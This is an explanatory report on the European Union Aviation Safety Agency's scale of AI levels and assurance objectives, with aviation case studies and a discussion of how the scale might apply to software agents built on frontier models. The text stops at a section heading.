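# EASA's AI levels applied to agents built on frontier models

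## What are EASA's AI levels, and what were they made for?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regulates aviation safety for the European Union. It certifies aircraft and equipment, approves the organisations that build and maintain them, and drafts technical rules. Its remit also covers air traffic control, airports, drones and crew training. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), EASA set up an internal task force on artificial intelligence (AI) in October 2018, and its work on AI includes a scale of AI levels.

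EASA's AI levels sort AI-based systems by how they divide authority between the machine and its end user, such as a pilot or controller. An AI-based system is a whole system that contains at least one machine-learning model. A Level 1 system assists a person. A Level 2 system works alongside a person and can act. A Level 3 system acts on its own authority, with a person at a distance or nobody there. EASA uses the level, along with the severity of a possible failure, to decide how much evidence a developer must produce.

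### Evidence before use

Aviation regulators require evidence that a system is safe before it goes into operation. A manufacturer cannot fit a new flight computer to an airliner and find out in service how well it works. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), EASA's American counterpart, likewise requires evidence that AI is safe before it is used in aviation.

Engineers call this work assurance, meaning planned, systematic activity that gives good grounds for believing that developers have found and corrected the errors in a system. For conventional software, engineers write down what the system must do, break that down into requirements for each component, write code to meet them, and check that the code does so. How thorough they have to be depends on the system's criticality, which is how bad the consequences of a failure would be. Software whose failure could bring down an aircraft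 gets the strictest treatment, while very little is required if a failure would only inconvenience passengers. The required thoroughness is expressed as an assurance level, called a development assurance level (DAL) for aircraft and a software assurance level (SWAL) for air traffic management.

Learned models fit this badly because nobody writes the rules that a neural network follows. Engineers choose the data, the architecture and the training procedure, and the behaviour results from training, so there is no line of code an inspector could read to check a requirement such as "recognise the runway in haze". According to the roadmap, a trained network with fixed weights can be fully deterministic, in that the same input always yields the same output, and still be unpredictable, because its response to a new input depends on how that input relates to the training data. In a paper for a conference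 of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds that performance can shift with the operating context, the quality of the data, cyber threats or a model update, and that users may trust the system's output too much or too little.

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which moves much of the burden of proof from the code to the data. In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on AI (March 2024), EASA wants developers to show that their data are correct, complete and representative, that the model performs adequately on unseen data, and that it stays robust in all foreseeable conditions. Developers also declare an operational domain, the set of conditions under which the system is designed to work. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft, describes this domain as a substitute for the lost traceability, because a developer who cannot trace an output to a rule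 can at least show that it arose within the declared conditions. These measures do not amount to full verification. EASA concedes that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box", and it asks for separate measures against the remaining risk.

### Three levels, and later a fourth

Issue 02 says that EASA based its proposed levels on industry forecasts of likely uses. Most companies planned to start with assisting functions, then move to systems that share work with people, and finally to more autonomous machines, and the three levels follow that sequence. The scale originally described what firms expected to build rather than ranking dangers, which matters for anyone who wants to use it for another purpose.

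At Level 1 (assistance to the human), the system informs or advises, and the person makes every decision and carries out every action. In one example from the roadmap, the system advises a busy crew on whether to divert to another airport, and the crew decide and fly any diversion themselves.

At Level 2, the system can select an action and carry it out by itself. The end user directs and oversees it and can override it at any time. EASA illustrates this level with Proxima, an imagined system that teams up with a pilot. Such an assistant might change a setting on its own while the pilot watches, ready to change it back.

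Level 3, advanced automation, gives the system full authority to make and implement decisions. The roadmap's examples come from drones and air taxis, where the long-term aim is flight without human intervention. In 2023, EASA judged that the technology available at the time could not adapt or manage uncertainty well enough for autonomous flight.

At Level 1 a person implements every decision, while from Level 2 up the machine may implement decisions too. Level 3 differs from Level 2 in how much authority the machine holds, where authority means the ability to make decisions without needing approval from the other member of the human-AI pair. At Level 2 the release of authority is partial, and the end user remains accountable throughout the operation. At Level 3 the end user's accountability can no longer be assumed, and EASA notes that its guidance for that level will have to consider how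 the transfer of authority affects accountability. Each of the three levels is divided into sub-levels A and B, which have their own tests.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that human operators must remain the sole decision-makers. It warned against rules that could be read as giving AI systems even limited operational authority where safety is critical. This objection applies even to Level 2, the middle of the scale, because that level grants limited authority. EASA's statements in the same article do not answer the objection directly, but they describe two limits. EASA would initially cap how critical an AI system's function may be, and it would not allow a safety-related system to learn while in operation.

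EASA's names for Level 2 have changed over time. Issue 02 calls the whole level "human-AI teaming". EASA (2026), which announces the next version of the paper, uses the phrase "human-AI cooperation and collaboration", even when describing Issue 02. In the new draft, according to the essay, "teaming" refers only to the upper half of Level 2.

The draft also adds a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information but doesn't deal directly with an end user and isn't linked to any decision. The essay's example is a system that processes sensor data in the background. EASA's conference paper attributes all four levels to the roadmap, although Issue 02 counted only three there.

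### The documents and their standing

Four documents carry the scheme.

| Document | Date | What it covers | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Roadmap 2.0 | May 2023 | EASA's vision and plan of work | Information only |
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance, expressly not definitive |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | General standards for Levels 1 and 2 | Proposed rules; comments closed in March 2026 |
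| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Adds Levels 0 and 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Draft; comments ran until 12 August 2026 |

None of them is yet binding law, but they can already affect a company with a project before the agency. According to the roadmap, EASA was already applying its concept papers to live certification projects through special conditions, requirements an authority sets where existing rules do not cover a novel feature. The first special condition on machine learning dates from April 2022 and opened the way for Level 1 applications in general aviation. Issue 02 also states that EASA may refer to its contents in an applicant's individual project.

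EASA's work on binding rules follows from the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, and its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that aviation rules take account of those requirements. EASA is doing this through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 and list seventeen regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, including those on airworthiness, air operations, controller licensing, drones, aerodromes and ground handling.

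NPA 2025-07 is the first half of that work. It proposes general standards on ethics, human factors and AI assurance for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that it also leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to attach the general standards to the rules of each aviation domain. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first proposal or issued the second.

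### What falls inside the scheme

Issue 02 covers only machine learning, chiefly supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples. It adds a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning, where the data have no labels, and defers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It mentions large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, in a single sentence. EASA classes them as "hybrid AI", which it planned to cover in later issues. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of agency slides from November 2025, also classes them as hybrid AI.

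Proposed Issue 03 widens the scope. EASA's announcement lists reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason over an explicit base of knowledge) among the additions, but does not mention language models. The essay on the draft says that it explicitly includes large language models and tentatively leaves room for off-the-shelf ones, under strict limits on criticality. According to the essay, the draft covers narrow AI, meaning systems for specific jobs in defined contexts. It excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could do any intellectual job, as beyond "what can presently be certified".

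A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. It is not a narrow system, since the same model can draft a contract or debug a program, and whether it counts as the general intelligence that EASA excludes is debatable. The most likely reading is that such a model could come under the scheme once someone gives it a particular function in aviation and declares the conditions in which it will work, and that without a function EASA would have nothing to classify.

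Much of the current interest in autonomy concerns agents. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies tools (such as a web browser or a command line), memory, permissions and a loop. On each turn of the loop, the model chooses an action, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result.

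An agent asked to fix a bug may read the files, run the tests, edit the code and run the tests again, working for hours after a single instruction. How much it does unsupervised depends heavily on its permissions. Two firms may use the same model, but one may set the scaffold to require a programmer's approval before every command, while the other lets it run overnight with nobody watching.

EASA wrote its levels for systems that do a known job in aviation, within a domain the developer has declared, and usually alongside a trained professional. It did not write them for agents in general use, such as a coding agent in an ordinary software company. No aviation authority oversees that agent, often nobody has declared the conditions it is fit for, and its user may be anyone with an account.

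EASA comes closest to such a case in its remarks on AI-based tools inside approved aviation organisations. It suggests that a tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but that it should be qualified at a level that matches the risk if the organisation relies on the output for safety-related work without that check. An agent that writes maintenance software for an airline might fall under that principle. Outside aviation, the levels can serve only as an analogy, though their underlying question of who may decide and act without whose approval also applies to agents.

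## How does EASA decide which level a system has?

The company seeking approval, which EASA calls the applicant, proposes a level for its system and has to justify it. EASA and the applicant then discuss the proposal case by case. To guide them, Issue 02 provides a table of six sub-levels, some rules for using it, and examples of systems on either side of most boundaries. The table classifies systems by which functions they perform and how much authority the end user keeps.

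### From four functions to six sub-levels

Researchers were grading automation long before EASA. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of software agents, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the idea in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), and EASA starts from their paper. They divide human information processing into four stages and match each one with a function that a machine can perform. In EASA's summary, the functions are:

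- **Information acquisition:** sensing and registering input.
- **Information analysis:** cognitive work such as holding information in memory and drawing inferences from it.
- **Decision-making:** selecting one of several alternatives.
- **Action implementation:** carrying out the choice.

In the 2000 model, designers can automate each function to a different degree. For example, a system might do nearly all the analysis but take no action. EASA gives each system a single level, so its scale cannot show this difference.

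EASA also draws on HARVIS, a research project that in 2019 separated automation that supports a person in a task from automation that performs the task itself. Level 1 systems support. Systems at Levels 2 and 3 decide and act automatically, and EASA sorts them by what the end user can still do:

- **Directed:** the end user actively monitors the system's tasks, and can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.
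- **Supervised:** the end user actively monitors and can intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions and actions in relative independence. The two share a picture of the situation.
- **Safeguarded:** the end user oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions where safety or security requires it.
- **Non-supervised:** no end user takes part, so nobody can override the system.

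Together these distinctions produce the six sub-levels.

| AI level | What the system does | End user's authority | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the acquisition or analysis of information | Full | Landing guidance on a cockpit display |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full | Suggested radio frequency |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Directed decisions and automatic action | Full | Automatic landing that the pilot can override |
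| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decisions and action | Partial | Virtual co-pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decisions and action | Limited, upon alerting | One operator watching a drone fleet |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decisions and action | None, as there is no end user | None given |

Levels 1A, 1B and 2A, the first three rows, differ in function, and the end user has full authority in all of them. From 2B upwards, the function is always automatic decision and action, and only the authority changes. The scale therefore measures function in its lower half and authority in its upper half, so moving from 1A to 1B is a different kind of change from moving from 2B to 3A.

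An earlier version of the scheme had five classes. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), a paper on autonomous drones, quotes EASA's older labels for automatic systems: "overseen and overridable", "overridable" and "non-overridable". Those labels depend on whether a person can stop the machine. While writing its guidance for Level 2, EASA found it needed a further split, which it based on authority. At 2B, a pilot can intervene in any action but still lack full authority, because the system has taken some decisions without waiting for approval.

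### Where one level ends and the next begins

Level 1A covers any improvement to the information a person receives, including predictions. Level 1B begins where the system helps the person choose a course of action, even if it offers only one option. In EASA's example, software listens to air traffic control on the radio, recognises a frequency and suggests it to the pilot, who can accept or amend it.

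The landing-guidance system made by the company Daedalean stays at 1A. It finds the runway with a camera and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct glide path. According to EASA, it suggests no action or decision. However, its listed functions include signaling when the pilot should abort a landing, which looks like advice on a decision and would make it 1B. The explanation may be that Daedalean's design assigns this signal to the main processing unit, not the neural network, and EASA does not classify parts without machine learning.

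A system can have a low level even when a lot depends on it. The landing guidance can contribute to failures that EASA rates as "Hazardous", the second most severe of its four classes. Another 1A system improves predictions of how fast aircraft climb and descend. These predictions are used to calculate flight trajectories for the whole European network, 300 million a day by EASA's rough estimate. Nobody could check each trajectory, but the system is still 1A because it suggests no action.

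Researchers outside EASA also use these categories. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes HaGen, a tool in which a language model drafts hazard scenarios for safety analysts. The paper places HaGen at 1A because an expert reviews every output before it enters any document used for certification. Expert review puts the tool at Level 1 but does not distinguish 1A from 1B, since a pilot also reviews the suggested radio frequency. A better reason for 1A is that a hazard scenario is analysis and does not recommend a course of action.

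At Level 2A the system may decide and act. EASA's example is an automatic landing. At decision height, the point at which the crew must either continue the landing or climb away, the system selects which to do. The pilot monitors the system throughout and can climb away even if it has selected landing.

A virtual co-pilot also decides and acts, but EASA puts it at 2B because it collaborates with the end user, whereas a 2A system cooperates. In cooperation, the system helps the end user reach their own goal, follows a predefined division of tasks, and reports what it does. In collaboration, the person and the machine pursue a shared goal and can redistribute tasks as they go. This requires good communication and a common picture of the situation, neither of which is required at 2A. EASA calls the common picture "shared situation awareness", though it notes that a machine represents the situation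 without being aware of it.

The allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that designers allow the system or the end user to take on. The allocation pattern is the set of tasks the system has at a particular moment. In EASA's example of a system that manages altitude, the scheme includes moving the flaps, setting the thrust and engaging the autopilot, but no tasks unrelated to altitude. In cruise, the pattern may include only monitoring and managing speed, while in the initial climb the system may also control the flaps, ailerons and thrust.

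The scheme is fixed at both 2A and 2B, but the pattern is predefined at 2A and dynamic at 2B. A predefined pattern can change during a flight, as the altitude example shows, but the designers decide in advance what changes and when. With a dynamic pattern, the pilot and the system can reassign tasks in response to events, as long as they stay within the scheme. Each task is assigned to only one of them at a time.

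EASA invented a system called Proxima to illustrate Level 2B, because most industry proposals were for Level 1 and it knew of no compelling Level 2 case outside research. In the scenario, a single pilot is flying an airliner from Paris to Frankfurt when the autopilot fails during the descent, so the pilot has to fly by hand. Proxima monitors the aircraft and the pilot, and depending on what it detects, it may start a conversation, operate aircraft systems or speak to air traffic control. EASA accepts that this partly reduces the pilot's authority over some tasks.

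A system reaches Level 3A when the end user can no longer intervene in every decision and action. EASA gives the example of an operator who oversees a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. This operator can override the system only where safety requires it, whereas a pilot working with a Level 2 system must be able to step in at any decision or action. In Issue 02, the boundary between 3A and 3B depends solely on whether the operation has an end user, and EASA left that boundary to be refined later.

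### When a person approves and the machine acts

The boundary between 1B and 2A is hard to place when a person approves an action and the machine then carries it out, and EASA's statements about it conflict. EASA writes in its description of 1B that the chosen action is "solely taken by the end user". It assigns to 2A any system that automatically carries out a course of action the end user has decided on, such as configuring the aircraft for its approach. Both statements put a system that acts after a person's approval at 2A.

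However, EASA notes just below the description of 1B that a Level 1 system may carry out actions automatically, depending on how the operator uses it, and that this does not affect the level. The radio example is consistent with this note. Once the pilot has accepted a frequency, either the pilot tunes the radio by hand or the software sends the frequency directly to the avionics. EASA classifies both versions as 1B, though it expects them to need different levels of assessment.

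Two explanations could reconcile these passages, though EASA states neither. Only recognising the spoken frequency requires a learned model, so one could treat tuning the radio as the work of a conventional subsystem, which does not affect the classification. However, the note refers to action by the AI-based system itself. Alternatively, a single accepted entry might be too small to count as a "course of actions".

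The radio example covers a single accepted entry more specifically, so 1B seems more likely in that case. If one approval starts a whole sequence of steps, the 2A sentence fits better. The difference also matters for software agents, since many prompt for permission before running a command.

### Rules for applying the table

EASA tells applicants to classify the whole AI-based system by its high-level tasks. A high-level task, such as "descend the aircraft", is a group of tasks described at the highest level at which human and machine interact. Applicants leave out tasks that only the human performs and tasks that belong to subsystems without machine learning.

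EASA warns against dividing a system into small functions, because this can result in too high a level. The landing-guidance network, for example, determines which part of a camera image is a runway, and no pilot approves that step. Taken alone, the step might look like a non-supervised decision, which would put a simple display aid at level 3B. But the pilot's task is to land with the help of the display, and for that task the system only supplies information.

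Several levels often apply to one system, and the applicant then takes the highest level that the system reaches at its full capability. In the radio example, picking up the transmission and recognising the words are 1A functions, and suggesting a frequency is a 1B function, so the system is 1B. An applicant in doubt between two levels should assume the higher one.

Under these rules, the applicant can influence the classification by choosing how finely to describe the tasks. A broad description can hide a small function in which the machine decides alone, and a very detailed one can make almost any system look autonomous. EASA limits this freedom by requiring the applicant to document the end users, their goals and their high-level tasks before classifying the system.

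The resulting level is static. EASA contrasts this with an automation scale, on which the level can change during operation, for instance between phases of flight or when part of the system fails. An aircraft might rank high on such a scale while the autopilot flies it in cruise and low when the pilot takes over for landing. The AI level would stay the same throughout, because it is based on the most the system can do. A system capable of landing the aircraft remains at Level 2 even on a flight where the crew only use its advice.

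EASA needs a fixed level because the level helps determine which objectives (the numbered requirements in its guidance) the developer has to meet. The developer must know these while building the system, before anyone has flown with it. The allocation pattern describes the moment-to-moment changes that the level does not reflect.

A change to the design can change the level. If Daedalean connected its landing guidance to an autopilot without changing the neural network, EASA would expect a new classification, probably at Level 2 or higher.

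### A worked case: Boeing's auto-taxi system

The most detailed Level 2 example in Issue 02 that involves a real machine is an experimental Boeing system that steers an airliner on the ground. Boeing was studying it with EASA under a partnership contract. The steps below are in the order EASA expects applicants to follow.

The applicant first lists the system's end users, with their roles and expertise. Here they are the usual two pilots, but the one who would normally steer the aircraft monitors the system instead. Boeing treats maintenance staff, air traffic controllers and trainers as secondary for now.

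The pilots' high-level tasks are to activate the system, monitor it and override it if necessary. They can also amend its planned route or switch it off.

The **concept of operations** (ConOps) sets out who uses the system, for which tasks, under which conditions and how the work is divided. Boeing's ConOps includes a scenario at Seattle-Tacoma airport. After landing, the system listens for the flight's call sign and processes the clearance, which is ground control's permission to taxi along a particular route. It reads the clearance back over the radio, plans a route and displays it to the pilots. They confirm the route and activate the system, which operates the thrust, nosewheel steering and brakes. A laser sensor detects obstacles, and the system stops, follows them or goes around them. If ground control changes the clearance, the system adjusts the route and reads back the new instruction.

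The applicant then does a functional analysis, which breaks the system down into functions and assigns them to its parts. Boeing used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of modeling a system as feedback loops and looking for unsafe commands within them. In Boeing's analysis, the pilots have ultimate authority over the aircraft's movement, and the software is responsible for the readback, for planning the route and getting the pilots' approval of it, and for avoiding obstacles.

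The system controls the aircraft as well as advising, which rules out Level 1. Its tasks are predefined, and it does not exchange them with the pilots during the taxi, which corresponds to Level 2A. In its breakdown of the functions, EASA places detecting the taxiway centreline and obstacles at 1A, avoiding the obstacles at 2A, and no function at 2B.

The readback complicates the classification because the system sends it to ground control automatically, without separate approval from a pilot. The case study acknowledges that this gives the machine some authority and leaves the pilots with only partial authority, which is the distinguishing feature of 2B. It still classifies the system as 2A, on the ground that a system should have the level it "most closely aligns with" and that one or a few features of a higher level should not move it up.

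This best-fit reasoning contradicts EASA's rule that the highest level counts. On the rules as written, 2B is the better answer. The auto-taxi system does not really fit 2B, as it lacks the dynamic division of tasks, but it does not fit 2A exactly either, and EASA says to take the higher level in case of doubt. One could defend 2A by treating the readback as a small function inside the larger task of taxiing, so that the warning against slicing applies. But EASA lists communication among the high-level tasks in the Proxima example, and it is hard to see why speaking to ground control should count for less here.

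The case study is an illustration, not an approval, so another applicant could not safely rely on it as a precedent. Boeing could also remove the problem by having a pilot confirm each readback before the system transmits it. The pilots would then have full authority again and the system would be at 2A, but it would reduce their workload less than intended.

### What Proposed Issue 03 changes

Under Issue 02, the lowest level an AI-based system can have is 1A. EASA's new Level 0, which is below 1A, requires that a system have no direct interaction with an end user and no link to decision-making.

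*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* gives a simpler test, in which only direct contact with an end user separates Level 0 from Level 1. This test and EASA's description could assign different levels to a system whose output reaches people indirectly, possibly including the software that predicts climb and descent rates. Its results feed into a larger trajectory calculation, so one could argue that nobody deals with it directly, and the essay's test might then put it at Level 0. But people base decisions on the finished trajectories, which should keep it at Level 1 under EASA's description.

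The essay reduces the draft scale to asking, in order, whether a person is directly in the loop, who makes the decision, and how much authority the machine has been given. The new level so adds a third criterion, contact with a person, at the bottom of a scale that already combined function and authority.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft keeps the distinction between 3A and 3B and adds two forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only after an alert, which matches 3A. In delegated oversight, developers build an independent "operational oversight system" that emulates a watchful human, which would most naturally suit 3B. If delegated oversight does belong to 3B, the meaning of that level would change from nothing monitoring the system to no person monitoring it during the operation. Both forms are intended to satisfy Article 14 of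 the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but whether a machine can meet that requirement in place of a person is open to dispute.

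## How does the amount of assurance change with the level?

EASA bases how much a developer must prove on the system's AI level and its assurance level, which reflects how bad a failure would be. Chapter D of Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper* combines them in a table of 130 objectives, counting the versions for supervised and unsupervised learning separately. The table gives the AI levels at which each objective applies and how strictly the developer must meet it at each assurance level.

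### Two criteria

Some objectives apply to every system from 1A to 2B, while others start at 1B, 2A or 2B. Moving a system to a higher level therefore adds objectives and removes none, at least up to Level 2, the highest level Issue 02 covers.

The assurance level determines how strictly each objective applies. At the strictest, the developer must satisfy the objective "with independence", which in aviation generally means that someone other than the person who did the work checks it. Below that, the developer must still satisfy the objective, but without the separate check. At the most lenient, EASA leaves the objective to the applicant's discretion. The table runs from DAL A, the most demanding level, to DAL D for aircraft, and from SWAL 1 to SWAL 4 for air traffic management.

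EASA calls the AI level "rather independent" of criticality, and notes that a Level 1A application could be safety-critical. Daedalean's landing guidance, which can contribute to a Hazardous failure, is an example. Conversely, a system could trade tasks freely with a person and still have little effect on safety.

Neither criterion can therefore replace the other. Level 2B does not determine how thoroughly a system's developer must test the neural network, nor does DAL C determine whether the pilot must be able to reassign tasks to the system in flight.

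### The four building blocks

EASA groups the objectives into four building blocks.

| Building block | Objectives | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness analysis | 21 | Describing and classifying the system; safety, security and ethics |
| AI assurance | 63 | Data, training, testing, implementation, and explanations for engineers and investigators |
| Human factors | 44 | Explanations for the end user, teamwork, interfaces, errors and failures |
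| Safety risk mitigation | 2 | Extra protection against risks that remain |

The full trustworthiness analysis is always compulsory. Part of it could hardly be optional, because it produces the two criteria. Objective CL-01 requires the applicant to classify the system, and SA-01 requires the safety assessment that leads to an assurance level. But the analysis also includes eight ethics objectives, so even the developer of a simple display aid has to assess its environmental impact (ET-06) and the risk that its users will lose their skills (ET-08). In domains that give systems a separate security assurance level, however, the applicant and the authority can negotiate some security objectives at the lower end.

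The depth of the other three blocks varies with both criteria. AI assurance, the largest of the three, covers a model's development from requirements through data collection and training to installation in software or hardware. Human factors covers the people who use the finished system.

Safety risk mitigation addresses what the developer cannot explain or verify. A developer might, for example, monitor the model's output and switch to a conventional backup when the output looks wrong. EASA allows such measures to make up for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, but not for gaps in the trustworthiness analysis, which includes the safety assessment.

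### What a higher AI level adds

At Level 1A, EASA expects people to work with the equipment much as they do now, so it considers existing rules on interface design sufficient. For large aeroplanes, the main rule is CS 25.1302, which requires a flight deck that helps prevent crew errors and lets the crew manage those that still occur. In air traffic management, EASA found no equivalent domain-wide requirement to which it could attach human-factors rules for AI.

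From Level 1B upwards, the end user needs explanations. A pilot who receives a suggestion has to decide whether to follow it, and objective EXP-12 requires an explanation good enough to judge whether the suggestion is appropriate. EASA lists possible contents, such as the goal behind the suggestion, the data sources, and any trade-off between cost and risk. Long explanations take attention that a busy crew may not have, so the developer also has to decide how detailed the explanation should be (EXP-13) and when it should appear (EXP-15). For instance, if a system can lower the landing gear, EASA wants the crew to know before it does so, because the aircraft will fly differently with the gear down.

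At Level 2A the system acts, so it must report what it has decided and done in time for the end user to check or veto it. EASA compares this to the "two man rule" in cockpits and control rooms, where a colleague cross-checks certain decisions before anyone carries them out. Objective HF-04 applies this practice to AI: a system must ask for a cross-check wherever procedures require one.

The amount of assurance increases most at Level 2B. EASA's section on teaming contains nine objectives, HF-01 to HF-09, which EASA says apply to collaborative systems, although its notes on HF-04 also refer to Level 2A. HF-03 requires the system to support shared situation awareness. In practice, the system's representation of the situation must match the pilot's understanding, and the system must be able to revise that representation when the pilot asks.

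HF-09 requires the system to change the division of tasks, or accept a change, during the operation. EASA distinguishes large adjustments from small ones. A pilot might make a large adjustment by handing over all radio communication for the rest of the flight, or a small one by asking the system to run a single check while the pilot is on the radio.

Other objectives in the group go further. Under HF-05, the system must recognise when the end user's strategy is not the best available, argue for a better one, and handle a refusal. Under HF-07, it must detect poor decisions when time is short, and EASA suggests, among other methods, listening for stress in the user's voice. A developer who takes a system from 1B to 2B must build these capabilities as well as document them.

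EASA anticipated no change to the EU's aircraft certification framework for systems at 1A, 1B or 2A, but at 2B it expected to need new guidance and perhaps changes to the certification specifications. In March 2024 it also thought that 2B and above would probably require further breakthroughs in communication and reasoning. Language models have since improved a great deal at both, so the harder part may now be producing evidence that such a system is safe.

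Some objectives depend on how the developer builds the system. HF-10 to HF-15 apply only if the system uses spoken natural language, and another group applies only if it recognises gestures. If the developer buys a ready-made model, RU-03 requires the developer to analyse the functions the system will not use and prepare to deactivate them.

### What a higher assurance level adds

The clearest example is LM-04, which requires the developer to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A model generalises when it performs about as well on new data as on the data it learned from. A bound is an upper limit on the difference in performance, given with a stated degree of confidence.

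Hoeffding's inequality illustrates such a bound. Suppose a developer tests a finished model on *n* examples, drawn independently from the conditions the model will meet in service. The probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than ε is then at most 2·exp(−2nε²). To be 99.9% sure of the error rate to within one percentage point, the developer needs about 38,000 examples. Being equally sure to within a tenth of a point takes about 3.8 million, because ten times the precision requires a hundred times the data. The bound no longer holds if the test examples do not resemble real conditions, which helps explain why EASA emphasizes declaring the operational domain.

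Meeting LM-04 is harder than doing this calculation because the developer has to anticipate the bounds. LM-14 then requires checking them against the test data. For large neural networks, bounds derived from theory in advance are often too loose to be useful.

Developers very probably have to meet LM-04 at DAL C but not at DAL D. EASA limits unsupervised learning to DAL D for now because it considers methods for meeting objectives such as LM-04 still immature. That limit would achieve nothing if LM-04 were also compulsory at DAL D. The same may be true of other objectives that call for similar evidence, such as showing that training is reproducible (LM-07) or that the learning algorithm is stable (LM-11).

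Even at a lower assurance level, EASA expects the developer to define the data requirements, keep the training and test data apart, and measure performance on the test set.

### One function in four versions

EASA's example of a collaborative task is a descent in which the system manages speed, using throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim. Suppose a developer builds this at Level 2B, along with a Level 1B version that only recommends speeds and leaves every control to the pilot. Suppose also that the model in both versions uses supervised learning, and that each version could be at DAL D or DAL C.

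| Objective | 1B, DAL D | 1B, DAL C | 2B, DAL D | 2B, DAL C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness analysis | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Performance on test data (LM-09) | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Generalisation bounds (LM-04, LM-14) | Discretionary | Required | Discretionary | Required |
| Explanation that helps the user judge the output (EXP-12) | Required | Required | Required | Required |
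| Shared situation awareness (HF-03) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Required | Required |
| Changing who does which task (HF-09) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Required | Required |
| Need for extra risk mitigation (SRM-01) | Least likely | More likely | More likely | Most likely |

These entries follow from EASA's explanations of the objectives, and an applicant would have to confirm each one against the symbols in EASA's table.

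When the 1B version moves from DAL D to DAL C, its developer has to quantify how much worse the speed recommendations could be in service than in development. The pilot still sees the same recommendations with the same explanations.

Going from 1B to 2B at the same DAL changes how the pilot and the system work together, but not the bounds. At 2B, if air traffic control imposes a speed limit that only the pilot has heard, the system must be able to take it into account once the pilot tells it. If the pilot becomes overloaded, the two must be able to redistribute the work.

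Roughly, a higher AI level adds human-factors duties, while a more critical function adds technical rigour. Safety risk mitigation is the clearest exception, because EASA considers a system more likely to need it if its AI level is higher or its function is more critical.

The separation also weakens once a developer starts building the system. Detecting stress in a pilot's voice is a human-factors duty, but it probably requires a separate learned model with its own data, tests and assurance level. EASA designed the teaming objectives with a "system of systems" in mind, so a higher AI level can add technical work just by adding components to assure.

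Authority can also affect criticality. If the 1B version recommends a dangerous speed, the pilot may notice and ignore it, whereas the 2B version may already have moved the throttles by then. A safety assessment could well rate that failure as more severe and raise the assurance level, even though the model and its errors are the same. The DAL D column for the 2B version isolates the effect of the AI level, but a real system that controlled an airliner's speed might not qualify for DAL D. EASA's phrase "rather independent" allows for this connection.

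### What EASA will not accept yet

EASA will not accept an application whose function is too critical, even if it meets the objectives. For supervised learning, it will initially exclude applications whose machine-learning components contain anything at DAL A or B. EASA's reasons are that there is little operational experience with the guidance and no agreed way yet to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the top levels. For unsupervised learning, the limit is lower, at DAL D.

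| Type of learning | Aircraft components | Air traffic components |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | DAL C or D | SWAL 3 or 4 |
| Unsupervised | DAL D | SWAL 4 |

EASA accepts supervised learning up to DAL C for aircraft components but excludes it at SWAL 2 for air traffic components. Its table of objectives puts the two levels in the same column, which suggests that they call for the same rigour. EASA does not explain the difference, and an air traffic supplier could reasonably question the exclusion.

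Aircraft engineers can often give a component a lower assurance level than its function would suggest, for example because an independent component would catch its errors. EASA does not currently allow this for items inside a machine-learning component, so developers cannot use it to avoid the ceiling.

None of these ceilings depends on the AI level. A Hazardous failure normally leads to DAL B, so if the network in Daedalean's landing guidance were assigned DAL B, EASA would not accept it at first, even though the system only displays information. A Level 2B assistant at DAL D would be eligible to apply. Within the scope of Issue 02, a higher AI level adds work but does not exclude a system.

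The ceilings may rise as standards appear. EASA expects a joint group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE to supply some of the missing methods. That group's standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is due to be published at the end of 2026, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems.

EASA also limits Issue 02 to models that are "frozen" at the time of approval, which excludes those that keep learning in service. This is because a test result under LM-09 applies only to the weights that were tested. If the weights change, nobody knows whether the result still holds.

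A developer can still retrain a model and submit the new version. EASA expects to need guidance on when a change to an approved AI design counts as major or minor. Operating conditions can also change while the model stays frozen, so EASA wants systems that can monitor whether their inputs stay within the declared boundaries (EXP-05), and organisations that keep assessing safety with operational data.

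### From guidance to proposed rules

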